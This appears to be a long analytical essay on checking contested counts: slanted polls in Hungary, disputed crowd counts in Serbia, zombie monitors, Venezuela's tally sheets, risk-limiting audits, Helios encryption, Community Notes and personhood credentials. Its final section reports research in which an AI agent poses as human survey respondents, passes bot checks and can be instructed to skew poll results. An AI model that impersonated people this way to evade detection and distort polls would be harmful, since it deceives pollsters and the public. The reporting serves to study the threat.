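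Many voters did not expect the result. Telex's *Those who expect Fidesz to lose the election are a majority* (2026) reports the Publicus Institute's telephone survey of 1,002 adults from March 27 to 30. Forty-nine percent wanted Fidesz to lose and 35 percent did not, but only 39 percent expected it to lose and 38 percent did not.

A manipulator would want this gap between what people wish for and what they expect. Átlátszó's *A massive gap is developing between polling results* notes that media and politicians close to Fidesz gave heavy coverage to polls with Tisza behind, and that such polls can demoralize the other side. But voters had other reasons to expect a Fidesz victory. It had won a two-thirds majority in each of the previous four elections. In 2022, the independent pollsters had Fidesz ahead but greatly overestimated the opposition, which lost by 54 percent to 34. Someone who remembered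 that election could reasonably doubt Tisza's lead in 2026 without believing the government's pollsters.

People could also expect Fidesz to win while knowing that most people opposed it. Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in individual constituencies. In March Századvég, the Orbán government's leading research institute, privately predicted that Fidesz would lose the party-list vote but might still win 66 constituencies and stay in power. Publicus asked who would win the election, so its figures don't measure how many people were wrong about the majority. People also drew their expectations from different sources. Seventy-one percent of Tisza's voters said that most of their neighbours and acquaintances expected Tisza to win, and the same share of Fidesz's voters said this about Fidesz.

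The slanted polls' contribution to all this is unknown. They did not prevent a landslide, perhaps partly because people vote in secret. A voter who thinks she is in the minority can still vote as she likes at no risk, but joining a protest can be dangerous if few others come. False polls may therefore do more to prevent protests than to change elections.

The polls may have misled the government more than its opponents. Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves*, based on interviews with nearly twenty people with inside knowledge of Fidesz, describes a private survey that Orbán ordered from Századvég shortly before the vote. It put Fidesz two points ahead, and the party's leaders believed it even though Nézőpont, another friendly institute, found that Tisza's support was growing. On election night they took the independent pollsters' figures for an attempt to make a Fidesz victory look illegitimate,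 but the party won only ten constituencies.

The party had also fooled itself about crowds. Each local leader had to recruit 200 people for a group that would promote Fidesz online. To fill the quota, one politician enrolled one of their children and an 80-year-old neighbour. According to a former official, many people came to the government's Peace March on March 15 only in exchange for meals and vouchers.

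These sources had an interest in saying that they were mistaken instead of dishonest. But their account is easier to believe because a private poll for the party's own leaders is useless as propaganda. The error may also have an innocent explanation. Századvég's last poll and McLaughlin's both used face-to-face interviews, and people who fear the government may not tell a stranger at the door that they plan to vote against it. In that case, the government's power over people distorted its own information. Two polls by firms with ties to the government are too few to distinguish this from biased analysis.

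### Serbia's police and the Archive of Public Gatherings

Outsiders can check a crowd count more easily than a poll because people photograph crowds. They have done so repeatedly in Serbia since November 2024, when the collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad killed 16 people and set off student-led protests. After a large rally, the interior ministry and the Archive of Public Gatherings, a small independent group, publish separate figures.

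The two disagreed about the student movement's largest rally in March 2025 (Janjevic, 2025, *Serbia*) and about a rally that June (The Brussels Times, *Serbia*). Kosanović (2025), in *Serbian Ministry of Interior Claims That Nearly 50,000 People Attended the Gathering*, checked the figures for two rival gatherings on the same day. Kekic (2026), in *Mass protest in Belgrade signals declining support for government*, and *Arhiv javnih skupova objavio koliko je ljudi bilo na skupu* (2026) cover two of the most recent disputes.

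| Gathering in Belgrade | Attitude to the government | Official figure | Independent count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Against | 107,000 | 275,000–325,000 | Janjevic |
| June 2025 | Against | 36,000 | about 140,000 | The Brussels Times |
| November 2025 | For | 47,500 | 14,000 | Kosanović |
| November 2025 | Against | 2,600 | 10,000 | Kosanović |
| May 2026 | Against | about 34,000 | 180,000–190,000 | Kekic |
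| June 2026 | For | 207,000 | 32,500 | *Arhiv javnih skupova objavio koliko je ljudi bilo na skupu* |

The official figures were between a fifth and just over a third of the independent ones for crowds opposing the government, and three to six times the independent ones for crowds supporting it. A crude count made honestly should err in the same direction for both sides. The Paris police, for example, added 10 percent to their count of every march.

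The Serbian interior ministry has said that police follow no set procedure when they estimate crowds. In November 2026 the Archive asked the ministry how it had arrived at its figures for five gatherings. According to Mašina's *MUP procenjuje broj ljudi na protestima „opažanjem”* (2026), the ministry answered that officers relied on what they saw and on their experience, and considered the size and layout of the space. It supplied no measurements, notes or times. A year and a half earlier, the anti-corruption group Transparentnost Srbija had asked for the documents behind the estimate for a rally in April 2025. The ministry said it had none, and the group then asked whether anyone had been disciplined for failing to prepare them.

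The Archive mostly counts heads. Aleksandar Gubaš, a member of the Archive, explains in Diplomacy & Commerce's *The Changing Face of Protest* that volunteers mark each person on a photograph by hand and use software only to add up the marks, because programs that recognize people made too many mistakes. For the June 2026 rally they used an aerial image with pixels about 6 centimetres across, so a head would be roughly three pixels wide. Gubaš says that anyone with the same pictures and two or three hours can repeat a count.

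Counting a very large crowd requires an estimate of its density. In May 2026 the Archive multiplied 1.7 people per square metre by an area of 107,000 square metres, which gives about 182,000. Its published range of 180,000 to 190,000 looks too narrow, since the total would be 160,000 at 1.5 people per square metre and 214,000 at 2. Even so, the official figure would imply only one person for every three square metres, which would leave a square visibly half empty.

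Other difficulties limit the Archive's precision. Koledin (2023), in *B(r)ojno stanje*, lists several that Gubaš has met: darkness in winter, flags that hide people, passers-by who walk beside a march, and hostile football fans who do not want to be filmed. The count also depends on whether it covers the people standing in a square or those who then march, since the two numbers can differ by half. These effects are far too small to explain a fivefold difference.

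Gubaš sympathizes with some of the protests he counts, so government supporters have some reason to doubt him. But his figures have often disappointed the government's opponents. In May 2023 he counted 20,000 people at a protest where N1, a broadcaster critical of the government, reported 50,000. In the *Diplomacy & Commerce* interview, from around 2024, he called the idea of hundreds of thousands of people on the streets of Belgrade a myth. The Archive's figure of about 300,000 in March 2025 is more believable because it contradicted what Gubaš, one of its own members, had expected.

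President Aleksandar Vučić defended the low figure for May 2026 by saying that three official services had estimated between 30,500 and 34,300 people. But all three worked for the same government, so their agreement added little support. After the March 2025 rally, by contrast, he did not use the low official estimate of 107,000, which was still a large crowd, to dismiss the protest. RFE/RL's *Serbia's Vucic Says Government Gets 'The Message' After Biggest Protest In Decades* (2025) reports him saying that everyone in government had to understand the message when so many people gathered.

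The authorities could also reduce the size of the real crowd. European Western Balkans reports that several train lines to Belgrade stopped running before the May 2026 rally, and opposition politicians accused the authorities of obstructing the rally. Many Serbians may never have had to choose between the two counts. Gubaš thought in 2024 that most people probably did not know that a given protest had taken place, because much of the media ignored it. Greater trust in the Archive would have made no difference to people its count never reached.

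In October 2026 Vučić lost a parliamentary election to a list backed by the students. *Serbia's Vucic concedes defeat in historic election win for student protest movement* (2026) reports that he conceded that night. Early projections gave the students' list 52 percent and his 39.3 percent, according to Global Times' *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026).

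The polls had again conflicted. A Faktor Plus survey, cited in Eurasia Review's *Serbia Ahead Of Snap Parliamentary Elections* (2026), put Vučić's list ahead by 11.5 points. Gândul's *Alegeri cruciale în Serbia* (2026) reports that an Ipsos poll commissioned by Vučić's list put that list ahead by 7.4 points, while an independent poll by New Serbian Political Thought put the students ahead by 1.8. During the campaign, pro-government tabloids and senior members of the ruling party called independent pollsters "false researchers", according to Mediafax's *Alegeri parlamentare în Serbia*.

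The independent poll showed the right winner but understated the students' lead by about 11 points, a much larger error than Hungary's independent pollsters made. Ipsos understated it by 20 points. Nothing suggests that Ipsos falsified its results, and its election-night projection, made with the Serbian organization CeSID, showed the students well ahead. People may have hidden their support for the students from all the pollsters, or decided late. Turnout was close to 70 percent, while Ipsos had expected about 65. A pollster's independence did not guarantee an accurate count, and even voters who trusted the independent poll completely would have expected a close race.

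### Friendly verifiers

A government can find somebody to approve a count instead of changing it. The political scientists Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather study what they call low-quality election monitors, or zombie monitors. These groups look like serious international observers but approve elections that serious observers would criticize. The Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, has repeatedly sent observers who praised elections that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found badly flawed.

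Such monitors can help a government even if they persuade nobody completely. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an election was rigged. She assumes that honest monitors err 5 percent of the time and that dishonest ones say whatever suits their sponsors. When a respected monitor whom she trusts at 0.9 reports that the election was rigged, her estimate rises to 74 percent under the likelihood-ratio formula. Then a second group, which she has never heard of and trusts at 0.5, announces that the election was clean, and her estimate drops to 60 percent. Two more unknown groups saying the same would bring it back to about 30 percent.

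If she learns that the same government arranged all three groups, she stays at 60 percent. Revealing who invited and paid the monitors could therefore help more than vouching again for the respected group.

The certificates do not always convince the public. In Belarus in August 2020, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States called the presidential election open and competitive. Huge crowds protested the result anyway, and the government put the protests down by force.

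A losing side can also use a friendly verifier to challenge an honest count. After Donald Trump lost Arizona in 2020, Republicans in the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a company with no experience in election audits, to review about 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County. Its chief executive had promoted claims that the election was stolen, and groups that supported those claims paid for most of the review. In September 2021 the company reported that its hand count gave Joe Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

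This recount should have been especially persuasive because it came from a company on Trump's side. But the company's report also listed thousands of ballots it considered questionable. County officials rebutted nearly all of these claims, while Trump said the review had uncovered fraud. People who believed the fraud claims could ignore the recount and cite the list. No survey isolates the review's effect on opinion, but it did not end the dispute, since most Republicans still told YouGov in 2026 that Trump had received more votes than Biden. If a manipulator wants doubt to continue, holding a review may matter more than its findings.

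### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela, the opposition produced a rival count of an entire presidential election. The country's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to copies. On the night of July 28, 2024, the national electoral council, controlled by allies of President Nicolás Maduro, announced that he had won 51.2 percent of the vote and Edmundo González 44.2 percent. The council never published the results from individual polling stations.

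The council's first totals were suspicious in themselves. They gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. These are exactly 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the total, rounded to the nearest vote. The chance of real votes matching tenths of a percent this closely is about one in a hundred million. An official might have received only the rounded percentages and calculated the votes from them, which would be careless but not fraudulent. The council could have settled the matter by publishing the tally sheets.

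The opposition published its copies of the tally sheets instead. Its witnesses had collected about 83 percent of the sheets, which showed González with 67 percent of the vote and Maduro with 30. The missing sheets could not have reversed this, because they covered only about two million votes and González led by about four million. The opposition was not a neutral counter, but the sheets came from the government's machines and carried codes and signatures that others could examine. The Carter Center, an American organization that the council had invited to observe, said it could not verify the official result and that the election had not met international standards.

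It is hard to know how many Venezuelans believed the opposition's count, because people had reason to be careful with pollsters. But protests broke out the day after the vote, including in poor districts that had long supported the government, and many foreign governments refused to accept Maduro's claim of victory. More trust in the tally sheets would probably have changed little inside the country, where the courts and the army stayed loyal to him.

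Security forces arrested about 2,000 people in the weeks after the election, and more than 20 people died in the unrest. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began another term in January 2025. American forces captured Maduro a year later, and his vice president took over.

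## Trials of counts that can be checked without trusting the counter

Venezuela's opposition could show outsiders that it had won because the government's own machines had printed the evidence. Some counts produce such evidence by design, so that people who distrust the counter can check the result. In survey experiments, learning about these checks has usually raised people's confidence only a little, and mostly in the count they had read about. A losing candidate's accusations can easily outweigh that gain. After the 2020 presidential election, officials in Georgia counted five million ballots again by hand, and many Republicans still lost confidence.

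### Drawing ballots until the result is nearly certain

A risk-limiting audit checks a machine count against a random sample of the paper ballots. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, defines the risk limit as the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome before it becomes final. The procedure has five steps:

1. Officials publish the machine result and list where they have stored every ballot.
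2. They set the risk limit, for example at 10 percent.
3. They roll ten-sided dice in public and feed the digits into a published program, which picks the ballots.
4. Teams find those ballots and read them by hand.
5. If the sample is convincing enough, the audit stops. If not, officials draw more ballots, and they count all of them if the evidence never becomes strong enough.

A full hand count replaces the machine result. *SOBA* (2011) notes that such an audit can correct a wrong outcome but cannot overturn a right one, at least if people read the ballots accurately.

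The simplest and most widely tried method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, introduced. It stops when

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (1/2)ⁿ ≥ 1/α,

where p is the winner's reported share of the vote, n is the number of ballots drawn so far, k is how many of them are for the winner, and α is the risk limit. The left side is the likelihood ratio of the reported result against a tie.

Suppose the machines report a 55–45 result and the limit is 10 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit stops when the ratio reaches 10. If the sampled ballots split 55–45, the ratio is 1.65 after 100 ballots and just over 10 after 460. Chance makes some audits shorter and others longer. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*,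 calculate an average of about 470 ballots.

The rule's guarantee follows from the mathematics of fair bets. If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the ratio by a tenth, so the ratio changes like the money of a gambler making fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10 this way. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair, so the chance is even lower.

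The work depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters:

| Reported margin | Ballots needed on average | Nine audits in ten need no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 119 | 244 |
| 10 points | 469 | 974 |
| 2 points | 11,562 | 24,155 |
| 1 point | 46,150 | 96,469 |

Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues expected a typical audit to need about 300 ballots. That estimate assumes that officials check after each ballot whether they have enough evidence to stop. In practice, they draw many ballots at once, and checking only at the end of each round means examining more ballots than necessary. Zagórski and colleagues devised a rule for auditing in rounds that needs about half as many ballots in the first round.

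People still have to trust the custody of the paper and the randomness of the draw. If somebody swaps the ballots before the audit, the audit will confirm the false result. A manipulator who knows which ballots officials will pick can leave those alone and alter the rest, but rolling dice in public after officials have published the result mostly solves this problem. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that also helps with custody. Poll workers would sample ballots at the polling place on election night, before anyone moves them, by in effect tossing a weighted coin for each one. With a 1 percent sample and a 5 percent risk limit, this would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states, if the reported results were right.

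No audit of this kind checks whether the voters were eligible. It therefore cannot answer someone who believes that non-citizens or dead people voted.

### Whether audits raise confidence

Hearing only that an audit took place does little to raise voters' confidence. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) told 2,000 Americans that a Democrat had won a presidential race. Some also read that audits had not changed the outcome, and this did not make them more confident. Those who also read that one state's audit had found a difference of 0.02 percent or 1 percent were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but not clearly more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

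Reporting an error of even 1 percent could reassure people, because most Republicans in the survey thought that officials miscount more than 5 percent of ballots.

Jaffe and colleagues also asked people to choose which of two counties' results they trusted more. Posting the audit's findings publicly raised trust the most, and keeping them secret lowered it the most. Auditing 10 percent of the votes instead of 1 percent also raised trust, but finding 100 errors instead of none made no clear difference. Republicans and independents preferred audits run by an outside contractor, but Democrats trusted contractors less, probably because of partisan reviews like the one by Cyber Ninjas in Arizona.

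Risk-limiting audits are cheap because they check few ballots, but such small samples are hard for people to trust. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) described an election with about three million votes to 105 Americans. At first, 70 percent said that a risk-limiting audit would increase their confidence. That share fell to 44 percent after the researchers told them how many ballots the audit would examine, which ranged from 51 to 2,372. Among the 23 Republicans, the number fell from 20 to nine. The typical participant wanted officials to check 6.9 percent of the ballots, or about 200,000.

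Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than the statistics require, or running a separate audit in each county. Either change would make the audit more persuasive but add little information. The study's participants were few and well educated, and nobody explained to them why so few ballots are enough.

Explaining an audit seems to increase confidence in elections where it took place. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election. Pictures summarizing one jurisdiction's audit made people more confident in its elections, and a picture of the steps worked better than a picture of the results. But the pictures did not affect confidence in elections in people's own area, their state or the country.

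Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 4,538 people in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*. An official from Maricopa County, Arizona, explained on video how the county counts votes. The video raised trust in Maricopa's count by nearly 0.3 points on a four-point scale, but had almost no effect on trust in other elections. A national headcount would need many local explanations, or one that people believe applies everywhere.

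Some counties let the public look at the ballots. *Election Transparency* (Case, Atkeson and colleagues, 2026) tested a website from Leon County, Florida, that shows audit results and images of the ballots. Its surveys of about 2,400 Florida voters found that seeing an audit can increase confidence and that the interactive format looked promising. *Bridging the knowledge gap* (2026), from the advocacy group Verified Voting, also found that likely voters supported risk-limiting audits after learning about them, with notable gains among Republicans and independents. But it is easier for voters to support audits than to accept the result of one when their own candidate has lost.

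Georgia's 2020 presidential election was a harder test. The machine count had Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 0.3 percent. With a 10 percent risk limit, BRAVO would have required about half a million randomly chosen ballots on average. The Carter Center, which observed the audit, explains that finding those ballots would have been more work than counting all of them. Teams in all 159 counties instead sorted and counted just over five million ballots by hand (VotingWorks, *Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, 2020). The hand count confirmed Biden's victory, and the Georgia Secretary of State put the highest error rate in any county at 0.73 percent.

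Before the election, 93 percent of Georgia's Republicans were confident that officials would count their own vote as they intended. By January 2021, after the hand count, the share who were confident had fallen to 71 percent, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in Georgia’s 2020-21 Elections*. Niesse (2024) reports a different survey, in which 60 percent were confident after the 2020 election and nearly 98 percent after Trump won in 2024.

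Confidence might have fallen further without the hand count, since Trump was telling his supporters that the election had been stolen. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the share of Georgia voters who thought elections were fair and accurate rose from 56 to 73 percent after the 2022 midterms. Brad Raffensperger, the state's top election official, argues that audits help restore confidence, but the recovery is weak evidence for this because Republicans had also just won almost every statewide race. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections* suggests that confidence rose nationally in 2024 because influential politicians stopped alleging fraud.

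### Encrypted ballots on a public list

A paper audit does not let a voter confirm that her own ballot is in the count. End-to-end verifiable voting does, and it keeps her choice secret. Helios, an open-source system for online elections, works like this:

1. The voter's computer encrypts her choice and gives her a tracking code for the encrypted ballot.
2. She can cast the ballot or test it. If she tests it, the computer must reveal how it encrypted the ballot, so she can see whether it recorded her real choice. She then discards that ballot and makes a new one.
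3. Helios posts every encrypted ballot on a public list, where she can look for her code.
4. Anyone can combine the encrypted votes into a single encrypted total.
5. Trustees, who each hold part of the secret key, decrypt only the total and publish a proof that they did it correctly.

It is possible to add up votes without reading them because of the way Helios encrypts them. It turns a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, into the pair

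(gʳ, gᵛyʳ),

where g and y are public numbers and r is a random number that the voter's computer picks. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying everyone's pairs together gives (gᴿ, gⱽyᴿ), where V is the number of yes votes and R is the sum of the random numbers. The secret key is the number x for which y = gˣ. The trustees use it to turn gᴿ into yᴿ, divide that out, and are left with gⱽ. They then try possible totals until one fits.

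Only a few voters need to test their ballots for everyone to benefit. If a hacked program changed one ballot in a hundred and 300 voters tested theirs at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. But those voters do have to make the effort, and somebody has to check the electoral roll, because an organizer who controls the roll could cast ballots for people who never voted.

In the autumn of 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios to elect its officers and directors. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, so nobody could ever learn the result. The association's statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, explains that it had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude.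 heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently worried more about collusion than about losing access to the result.

Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association reran the election. Turner reported on the news site Digit that the association had decided to require only two of the three parts in future. This makes a lost key less dangerous but collusion easier. Suppose each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key and a 2 percent chance of being willing to collude, and that these chances are independent.

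| Parts of the key needed | Chance that nobody can read the result | Chance that trustees can secretly read individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring every part of the key also gives each trustee a veto. A trustee who expected to dislike the result could pretend to have lost their part, and nobody could prove otherwise. In a disputed public election, this may be a more serious weakness than the risk of a trustee losing their part by accident.

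The system prevented anyone from announcing a false result, and members could see on the election page whose key was missing. But many of these voters were experts who could follow the proofs. There is little evidence on whether encrypted voting would raise trust among the general public, and a voter who cannot follow the proofs may find a result that can't be decrypted more alarming than an ordinary recount.

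### Rivals at the counting table

Older methods of checking require no mathematics. In many countries, representatives of the competing parties watch officials open the ballot boxes, and they can object to individual ballots and sign the tally sheet. The Carter Center recommends that American officials consider putting party volunteers on audit teams to increase trust. Participants in the study by Dalela and colleagues tended to say they would be more confident if all the parties had agreed on how many ballots to audit. The recommendation and the study give reasons to expect joint counting to help, but neither measures its effect on people whose side has lost.

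Independent groups can also run a parallel tally. They send observers to a random sample of polling stations to copy the result at each one, and compare their estimate with the official total. If a candidate's share typically varies by 15 points from one station to another, 1,000 stations are enough to estimate the national share to within about one point. A parallel tally can reveal that somebody changed the figures after they left the polling stations, but it can't rule out voter intimidation or earlier ballot stuffing. People also have to trust the group, unless it publishes the tally sheets, as Venezuela's opposition did.

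In 1988, such counts helped force Chile's dictatorship to accept defeat in a vote on whether General Augusto Pinochet should rule for another eight years. The government's first figures had him ahead, but results collected by the opposition and independent groups showed him losing. That night Fernando Matthei, the air force commander and a member of the junta, told reporters that the opposition had won, and his statement was persuasive because it went against his own side. The official result was 56 percent to 44 against Pinochet.

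A parallel tally that matches the official result does not always lead the loser to concede. In Ghana in 2012, a coalition of civic groups found that its tally agreed with the official presidential result, but the losing party challenged the result in court for eight months. Its candidate, Nana Akufo-Addo, conceded because the Supreme Court ruled against him, though the tally may have weakened his case.

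Parallel counting can also reduce fraud in the official count. During Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, the researchers Michael Callen and James Long told managers at about half of 471 polling centres that they would photograph the tally sheets. This reduced the theft of election materials by about 60 percent and the votes that officials recorded for well-connected candidates by about a quarter. If people later trust such a count more, they have good reason to, because it is more accurate.

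### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes applies the idea of rivals checking together to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Users write and rate the notes, so they do not have to wait for a professional fact-checker to look at a claim, as *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) points out. To find the notes that opponents both consider helpful, the program predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

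Here μ is the average of all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings, without asking raters about their politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for slant, and the note appears if iₙ is high enough.

Suppose 90 raters on the left have a viewpoint of 1 and ten on the right have a viewpoint of −1. If everyone on the left rates a note helpful (1) and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful (0), then, ignoring the average and differences in generosity, the formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. If 70 percent of each side likes another note, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is zero. The second note ranks higher, even though 70 percent of raters liked it and 90 percent liked the first. As with pollsters, agreement is better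 evidence when it comes from people with different loyalties.

Studies suggest that people trust these notes reasonably well. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), participants at least somewhat agreed with 73 percent of the fact-checks from an early version of the system. The experiments that compared users' notes and labels with those of experts suggest that trust may depend more on the explanation than on who wrote it.

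Notes often appear too late or not at all. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that posts spread less once a note was attached, but that notes may come too late for the early hours when posts spread fastest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had written accurate notes. X had not shown the note to everyone on 209 of those posts. Waiting for opponents to agree makes a note more credible but delays it, and opponents are least likely to agree during an election.

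X publishes the program and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they cannot easily tell whether the raters are real. A manipulator could run one group of fake accounts that rates like the left and another that rates like the right, then have both approve the same false note. The system would treat this as agreement between opponents.

### One person, one credential

A personhood credential is meant to keep such accounts out. Adler and colleagues (2024) define it in *Personhood credentials* as a credential whose issuer certifies that it believes the holder is a real person who has not received one from it before. A website can ask a user to prove that she holds a credential, which cryptography lets her do without revealing her name. The website can also limit how many accounts she opens with the credential.

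A verifier can check mathematically that a credential came from the issuer, but not that the issuer gave it to a real person. A dishonest issuer can create credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy that protects real holders also hides the invented ones. Suppose the waterworks town holds an online poll with one vote per credential. Only 60 of the 100 adults have enrolled, and they oppose the sale by 42 to 18. If the company controls the issuer, it can invent 40 more residents and win by 58 to 42. Publishing the number of credentials would not expose this, because the total matches the adult population. Someone would have to check a random sample of holders in person, which would take away some of their privacy.

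*SoK* (2024), a review of digital identity systems, also concludes that a service needs to know who issued a credential and have some human trust in that issuer.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person and people can choose one they trust. But someone could then collect a credential from each. This would hardly help someone build a swarm of a million accounts, since three issuers would still limit each person to three, but it is a serious problem for a headcount, in which one person could vote three times. Issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but they would have to share data about their users. Pollsters could instead report the results separately for each issuer. If holders from three issuers opposed the sale by similar margins and holders from a fourth overwhelmingly supported it, the fourth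 would deserve an investigation.

People disagree about whether they would trust one issuer or several. In interviews for *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design credential systems, some participants wanted the government to be the only issuer because one responsible body seemed simpler. Others wanted several issuers that could flag one another's misuse of data. The study did not test whether either arrangement would make people believe a poll.

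Governments have already restricted World, a private identity issuer co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. World scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, and has often paid them in cryptocurrency. Kenya suspended its scans in 2023, and a Kenyan court later ordered it to delete the data it had collected. Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning in 2024. In 2025 Brazil banned it from paying for scans, on the grounds that people who need money cannot freely consent. These authorities objected to how World collected and kept personal data, and did not accuse it of inventing people. But fewer people will enrol with an issuer they do not trust with their data, so a count of its users will be less representative. The orders also show that a government that wanted to control the count could shut down an independent issuer.

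### When most people cannot check

Few voters can follow a proof about encryption or explain why 470 ballots are enough to check an election with three million. Voters who once had to trust election officials may now have to trust statisticians, whom a manipulator can also discredit. Some of the people surveyed by Dalela and colleagues did not believe that so small a sample could make anyone 99 percent certain, so to them the mathematics was another claim by the authorities.

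A voter can benefit from a checkable count even if she does not check it herself. Suppose five organizations are able to check it, and she thinks each has only a 50 percent chance of finding and reporting a serious fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five would miss or hide the fault is about 3 percent. Their silence can reassure her even if she does not much trust any of them. This works only if false alarms are rare. A manipulator can pay one organization to announce a fault that does not exist, and a voter who cannot judge the evidence will hear experts disagreeing.

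A stronger reply is that the losing side may only need to check the count and concede. Voters who distrust the official counter would not need to understand the method, because they would hear the result from someone with a strong reason to deny it. Matthei did this in Chile. In the experiment by Carey and colleagues, Republican officials and judges who vouched for Biden's victory also persuaded some Republicans.

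People can still refuse to concede when a count can be checked. Georgia's hand count was overseen by Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, yet Trump rejected the result, just as he dismissed the Cyber Ninjas recount. He had little to lose by refusing, because most Republican voters stayed loyal to him. A checkable count is more likely to persuade others on the losing side, such as judges, local officials and future candidates, who may have more to lose by denying evidence that their colleagues can examine.

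In the waterworks town, the opponents could invite the company to help count the votes. If its representative signs a sheet that shows 70 votes against the sale, the newcomer does not need to trust her, because a dishonest representative would not have signed. If she refuses, the newcomer must again guess who is honest. The town could make that guess easier by agreeing beforehand that anyone who refuses to sign must point out the disputed ballots, so everyone at the meeting can look at them.

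## Tests of AI systems as fake respondents and as verifiers

Online pollsters cannot see who is answering, unlike observers at a vote count, who can see the ballots. AI agents can now complete online surveys and pass nearly all the usual checks for bots, though nobody has shown that they have changed a published poll. Fabricated polls have done more visible damage. In 2026 two firms confessed to making up polls, and President Trump used the second confession to attack the New York Times. People also ask AI models to check claims, which gives whoever controls a popular model some of the power that a vote counter has.

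### How an AI agent passes as a person

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an agent that poses as a different person in each survey. It receives an age, education, income, home state and party, and remembers its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It can also imitate a person's reading speed and mouse movements, and it makes spelling mistakes that match its assigned education.

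Westwood gave 300 of these invented people 20 attention checks, which are questions that careless respondents and simple bots tend to get wrong. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined nearly all the tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. One weakness was that it knew three-quarters of the US state capitals, more than most Americans would.

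The agent's political answers were easy to manipulate. Adding one instruction to favour the Republicans raised their candidate's share in a question about the 2028 election from 38 percent to 97 percent, and the opposite instruction cut it to 1 percent. The invented respondents' reported party membership stayed the same, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would not have noticed the manipulation.

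A small number of such answers can reverse a close poll. If n people answer honestly and one candidate leads by a share L, slightly more than nL fake supporters of the other candidate will overturn the lead. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters would overturn it. Westwood made this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and found that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed the leader. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, so 52 would have cost about $2.60, plus the cost of getting the accounts into the sample.

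The polls were very close, though, and a careful pollster would have called most of them a tie. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fakes. A large majority is harder to hide. Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 people online in a bigger town that opposes its own waterworks sale by 70 percent to 30. The company would need 401 fake respondents to show a majority for the sale, and about 1,330 to show 70 percent in favour. In the second case, more than half the sample would be fake, and the pollster would be much more likely to notice.

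### Whether it has happened

Westwood did not infiltrate a real poll. In most of the trials, the agent generated its answers directly, without working through a survey page. In *Reply to Westwood*, David Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that an agent can complete a survey if given the link. They object that it would also have to go undetected in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's device and behaviour over many surveys. They also say that Westwood withheld the code, but Westwood published all of it except the scripts that submit answers. PNAS, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026.

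Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and led a study that looked for AI agents in real surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore suspects that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned bots.

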